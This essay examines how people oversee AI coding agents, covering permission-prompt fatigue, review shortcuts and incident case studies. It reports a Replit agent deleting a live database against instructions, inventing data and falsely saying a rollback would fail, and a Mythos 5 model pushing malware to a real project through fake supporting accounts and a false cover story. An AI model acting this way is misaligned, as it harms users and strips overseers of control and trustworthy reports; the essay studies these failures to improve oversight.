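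Some of the 17 developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used passing tests as a substitute for reading code, much as others used plans. One agreed on the test cases with the agent, then reviewed the results, because a failed test is easier to spot than a fault in the code. Another would go further and not look at the code at all, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That is a consistent case for judging effects, but the condition is hard to meet, as METR's maintainers found with patches that had passed their tests.

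Developers relied on the agent most for work they knew least about. One shipped a feature in the programming language Go a month after starting to learn it, and said every line "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave the same answer. Such agreement offers some reassurance, but Shen and colleagues found that related AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults. A developer working on part of a larger system, however, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes they planned to throw away. The interviews show which shortcuts exist but not how common they are.

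Smaller studies found similar habits with permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

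Approval prompts don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even an alert, well-rested developer could approve the wrong script.

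### Fewer prompts

Developers have already reduced the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. During a week of use inside Amazon, Kiro's new automatic review sent about 30% of actions to an AI reviewer, which passed only 2% of those to the user. That is about 6 in every 1,000 actions, compared with 158 in every 1,000 tool calls in the earlier sample, although the two groups of users differed.

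None of these figures shows that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The rare-target experiments suggest they might, but a filter helps only if it passes on enough of the harmful actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and use Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates for illustration. A person who reviews everything misses 30 harmful actions. If a filter passes on 90 harmful actions and 90 harmless ones, the filter misses 10 and the person misses about 6, for a total of about 16. But if the filter passes on only 70 harmful actions, along with 70 harmless ones, about 35 get through, which is more than the 30 missed without a filter.

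*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that every prompt tires the reviewer. Under that assumption, safety is highest when the agent asks about only some of the actions that look risky. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) uses a simulation that also assumes fatigue, and adds that fewer prompts help only if the important ones remain. Both results depend on how quickly people tire, which is hard to know without testing real overseers.

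Narrower permissions can also reduce interruptions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which users set a boundary, such as allowing emails only to addresses at their own company, and saw another prompt only when the agent tried to cross it. Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the usual prompts, and 15 of 16 preferred the new system. This is good evidence that people will use such limits, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous request at the boundary.

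### Sorting by severity, rotating reviewers and planting errors

Another proposal is to save human attention for actions that could do serious or permanent damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Developers seem to want agents' actions sorted by risk in this way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy, developers asked for limits on agents, visible actions or a way to undo those actions.

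Reserving prompts for serious actions makes sense, because a missed error does little harm if someone can reverse it in a minute. But whoever sorts the actions has to predict their effects first. Removing an unused package looks minor and easy to reverse, so a sorting system might never have shown the chartkit command to a person. The luggage game also suggests that prompts reserved for serious actions could still fail for the rarest kinds. The surveys can't show whether people catch more harm when prompts are sorted this way, so an experiment would have to test it.

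Yu and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers, by limiting how many agent pull requests one person reviews and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation too, along with breaks and a rule against reviewers who benefit from the approval. They draw on research about other kinds of automation, not on trials with overseers of agents. Rotation might restore some attention if approval rises because people stop looking, but it would replace informed reviewers with uninformed ones if approval rises because people have learned what an agent does well. Second checks on approved work would at least provide the missing data on defects.

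Remedies for missing rare targets have had more testing, though mostly in image searches, and the results are discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

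Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in agents' work to see whether overseers catch them, and giving those who miss one a break or more training. The evidence from medical screening is mixed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not produce a higher catch rate than having two people read each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests a similar idea, describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

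For agents, a planted error also has to be harmless if someone approves it, as the altered prompts in Anthropic's experiment were. Even if such tests don't make people more attentive, a team that used them would learn how often its members catch errors, which it can't work out from the 97% of prompts they approve.

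## Cases in which accounts and effects disagreed

In a test with planted errors, somebody knows the right answers from the start, but in real incidents people work them out afterwards, often because they notice an effect that doesn't fit the account they accepted.

### A trusted contributor and slow logins

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools that comes with almost every version of Linux. An unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it alone for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In 2022 several accounts that nobody has traced to real people complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share the work. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

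Two releases of the compression tool XZ Utils, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain Linux machines that accept remote logins. The release notes described ordinary improvements and came from a contributor with more than two years of good work. The people who decide what goes into each Linux distribution had those notes, but they also had the code and could run the program.

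Some Fedora developers saw an effect of the xz backdoor before it was discovered. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, gave warnings about the new version of xz. Richard Jones, who works on Fedora, wrote after the discovery that Jia Tan had spent weeks trying to get that version into the distribution. Jones and his colleagues had worked with Jia Tan to fix the warnings, which the backdoor had caused. They had good evidence of a problem but relied on Jia Tan, the attacker, to help explain it.

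Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ backdoor while measuring something else. He noticed that remote logins on a Debian test system were using a surprising amount of processor time, and that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered some odd Valgrind warnings from a few weeks earlier, traced both problems to XZ, and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024.

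A half-second login delay is weak evidence of an attack, since most such delays have ordinary causes. This one mattered because Freund kept investigating until he could explain it, which few people would have done. He said the discovery took a lot of coincidences.

Distributions went back to an older version of the software within days. The backdoor had mostly reached test versions and distributions that update very quickly, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that used it. But going back to the older version would not have reversed anything an intruder had already done on an exposed machine.

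The XZ case shows a problem with judging contributors by results. Jia Tan's earlier patches mostly worked, and that record earned Jia Tan the right to publish releases. A long run of good results is strong evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence that a contributor isn't waiting for a chance to do harm. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, makes a related point about projects that now restrict submissions from strangers. Such limits reduce the number of poor submissions, but the malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted.

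### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. The application's live database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. A little over a week into the project, the agent deleted the data, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything without his permission.

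That instruction was only text in a chat, and the system did not enforce it. Lemkin never saw a request to delete the database, so he had no chance to refuse. He had reason to distrust the agent's reports, because by his account it had already invented data and misreported test results.

When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent wrote a long confession. Readers can check parts of it against Lemkin's posts, which included screenshots, and a public reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

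| What the agent told Lemkin | What the first-hand accounts support |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the database without permission | True. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. |
| It had "panicked" when database queries came back empty | Neither account can confirm this. |
| It had destroyed months of work | Doubtful. Lemkin had been building the application for little more than a week. |
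| A rollback could not restore the database | False. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. |

Headlines repeated the agent's statement that it "panicked", but that is the least useful part of its confession. The agent wrote that explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and a language model can produce such a sentence regardless of what caused it to run the command. A log could show that the queries came back empty, but not that the agent panicked.

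The agent's claim that a rollback would not work mattered most. Bad news from an agent is usually informative, but this was false. The agent may have guessed without knowing anything about Replit's backups. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up data he could still recover. Trying a rollback was a much better test than asking the agent again, though copying the current state first is sensible because a rollback can erase newer work.

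Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said Replit was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. That separation would have protected the data whatever the agent said or misunderstood. He also promised a planning-only mode.

### Fake reviewers in a UK government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. In one run, the model wrongly concluded that a real open-source program called myNetwork offered a way into the exercise network, and it submitted malicious code to the project as a pull request.

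Reuters (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, came across the pull request and posted a warning. The agent replied from the account that had submitted the code, saying the code was harmless. It also used a second account, supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to agree and press the maintainer to accept the change. According to The Decoder, one of the agent's accounts claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the review.

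Opinions were therefore two to one in favour of accepting the code, but the maintainer had no easy way to know that both favourable opinions came from the same source. An agent can add such support in minutes by opening another account and writing another review.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent altered the code after Demir's warning and claimed that the malicious part was accidentally left over from private testing. A maintainer who looked only at the latest version could have missed what Demir had objected to. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He then ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help assess it, and concluded that his warning had been right. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

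Accounts differ on who caught the attack. AISI's *Incident Report* credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the code, and separately mentions that a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, writes that the model disputed the maintainer's warning. Reuters checked archived messages and emails and reported that the student, Demir, gave the warning and the maintainer eventually agreed with him. The Reuters version seems the most reliable. It makes the case weaker evidence for ordinary review, because nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected the code without Demir. Reuters could not reach the maintainer.

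The project never merged the code, so there was nothing to reverse, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have been easy to delete from the project but not from the computers of people who had installed the update.

AISI's staff were also overseers and could have read the agent's reasoning, but an effect alerted them. On 28 July, their security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had already contacted real people.

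The model's reasoning might have reassured overseers anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often described the people it was targeting as simulated, on poor evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses an assistant would have the same file. The maintainer was a real person and could have refuted this reasoning at once, but saw only what the fake accounts wrote.

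Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the incident in simulation to compare what the model did with what it said when questioned. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, the model said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued attacking in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

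An overseer can get a correct answer from an agent and still be wrong about what the agent will do next, because an agent that recognises a harm may not avoid it. A "yes" to "Would this harm a real person?" is still an excellent reason to refuse. But six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked despite saying, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the wording, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

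### A healthcare platform whose operator did not read the code

Demir and Freund could both investigate a program once something seemed wrong. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a system she couldn't have written herself. A healthcare practice uses the system for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and studied six months of project records.

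She described each feature in ordinary language and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent's code then had to pass the project's tests. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the code. Finally, she tried the change herself on a private copy of the system. She could also have new agents audit larger parts of the platform, or ask models from several companies about a difficult decision without showing them one another's replies.

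Nothing could reach the live system without her approval, and the coding agents had no access to live data. File permissions and the system's design enforced this restriction, so unlike Lemkin's instruction, it did not depend on the agent's cooperation.

She told the researchers that she did not trust a test just because it passed. To check a test, the project recreated the fault the test was meant to catch and confirmed that the test then failed.

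The checks found problems, and the agent fixed each confirmed one, searched for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. Ferris and Bonilla don't count the defects found this way, but they compared the project's checks with four outside references: three lists of common security weaknesses and the US security rule for health data. Nobody had consulted these while building the checks. Of the 84 items in these references, 69 had a matching check. That is broad coverage for someone without training, but it doesn't show that each check worked or that the platform was secure.

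Several checks did not work. Some backup monitors confirmed that a step in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 20 checks should run, 5 crash and 14 of the rest pass, such a report shows 93%, although only 70% of the checks have passed. (These numbers are invented.)

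In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long-running job as a failure and triggered repeated repair attempts, which disrupted operations. This automatic check caused the harm because it could act on its own error. Ferris and Bonilla don't say how long the disruption lasted or whether anyone ever needed a backup that turned out to be unusable, which would have been the hardest failure to reverse.

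These false signals all came from software that was supposed to report effects, not from an agent arguing for its own work, but they misled the operator in much the same way. The message "backup completed" is only an account of a backup. To inspect the effect itself, she would have had to restore the backup and open some files. The clearest failures involved things like this that she couldn't see by trying a page on the private copy.

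The second agent didn't fully solve the problem either. It came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so both may have missed the same problems. Ferris and Bonilla also warn that the operator's account may be too favourable because she helped create both the platform and its checks. They had no comparison project, so they can't say whether her method led to fewer defects than another would have.

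### What the record leaves out

A single case can prove that a failure is possible. The XZ case showed that years of good work don't guarantee that a contributor is safe, and the Replit case showed that an agent may not know whether its damage is permanent. A well-documented case can also show how people discovered the failure, which a miss rate from an experiment usually can't.

These cases can't show how common such failures are. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), but that isn't a rate for ordinary use. AISI had allowed open internet access, and in a number of runs the instructions mistakenly suggested that the exercise could not be solved within the rules. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

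The larger problem is that incidents can be documented only if someone notices them. If the XZ backdoor had not slowed down logins, Freund would have had less reason to investigate, and the backdoor might have spread to far more machines. There may be other backdoors with no visible side effects, and even a carefully compiled collection of cases would omit them.

This also distorts the comparison between reasons and effects. Suppose overseers stop 50 harmful actions by reading the agent's plan, and discover another 50 only after they cause damage. Few people will hear about the first 50, because they never run, but the second 50 may produce incident reports. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that reading plans had never helped. Effects are therefore prominent in these cases partly because of how cases get recorded.

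Searching all the records, including those that nobody has complained about, reduces the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by an initial filter, and the review turned up no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

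Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system, so the rate among those that did would be higher than the four incidents suggest. The search also relied on a Claude model to recognise what other Claude models had done wrong, and it could examine only what the transcripts recorded. That second limit would matter even more on the healthcare platform, where an audit could stop running without leaving a failure for anyone to find.
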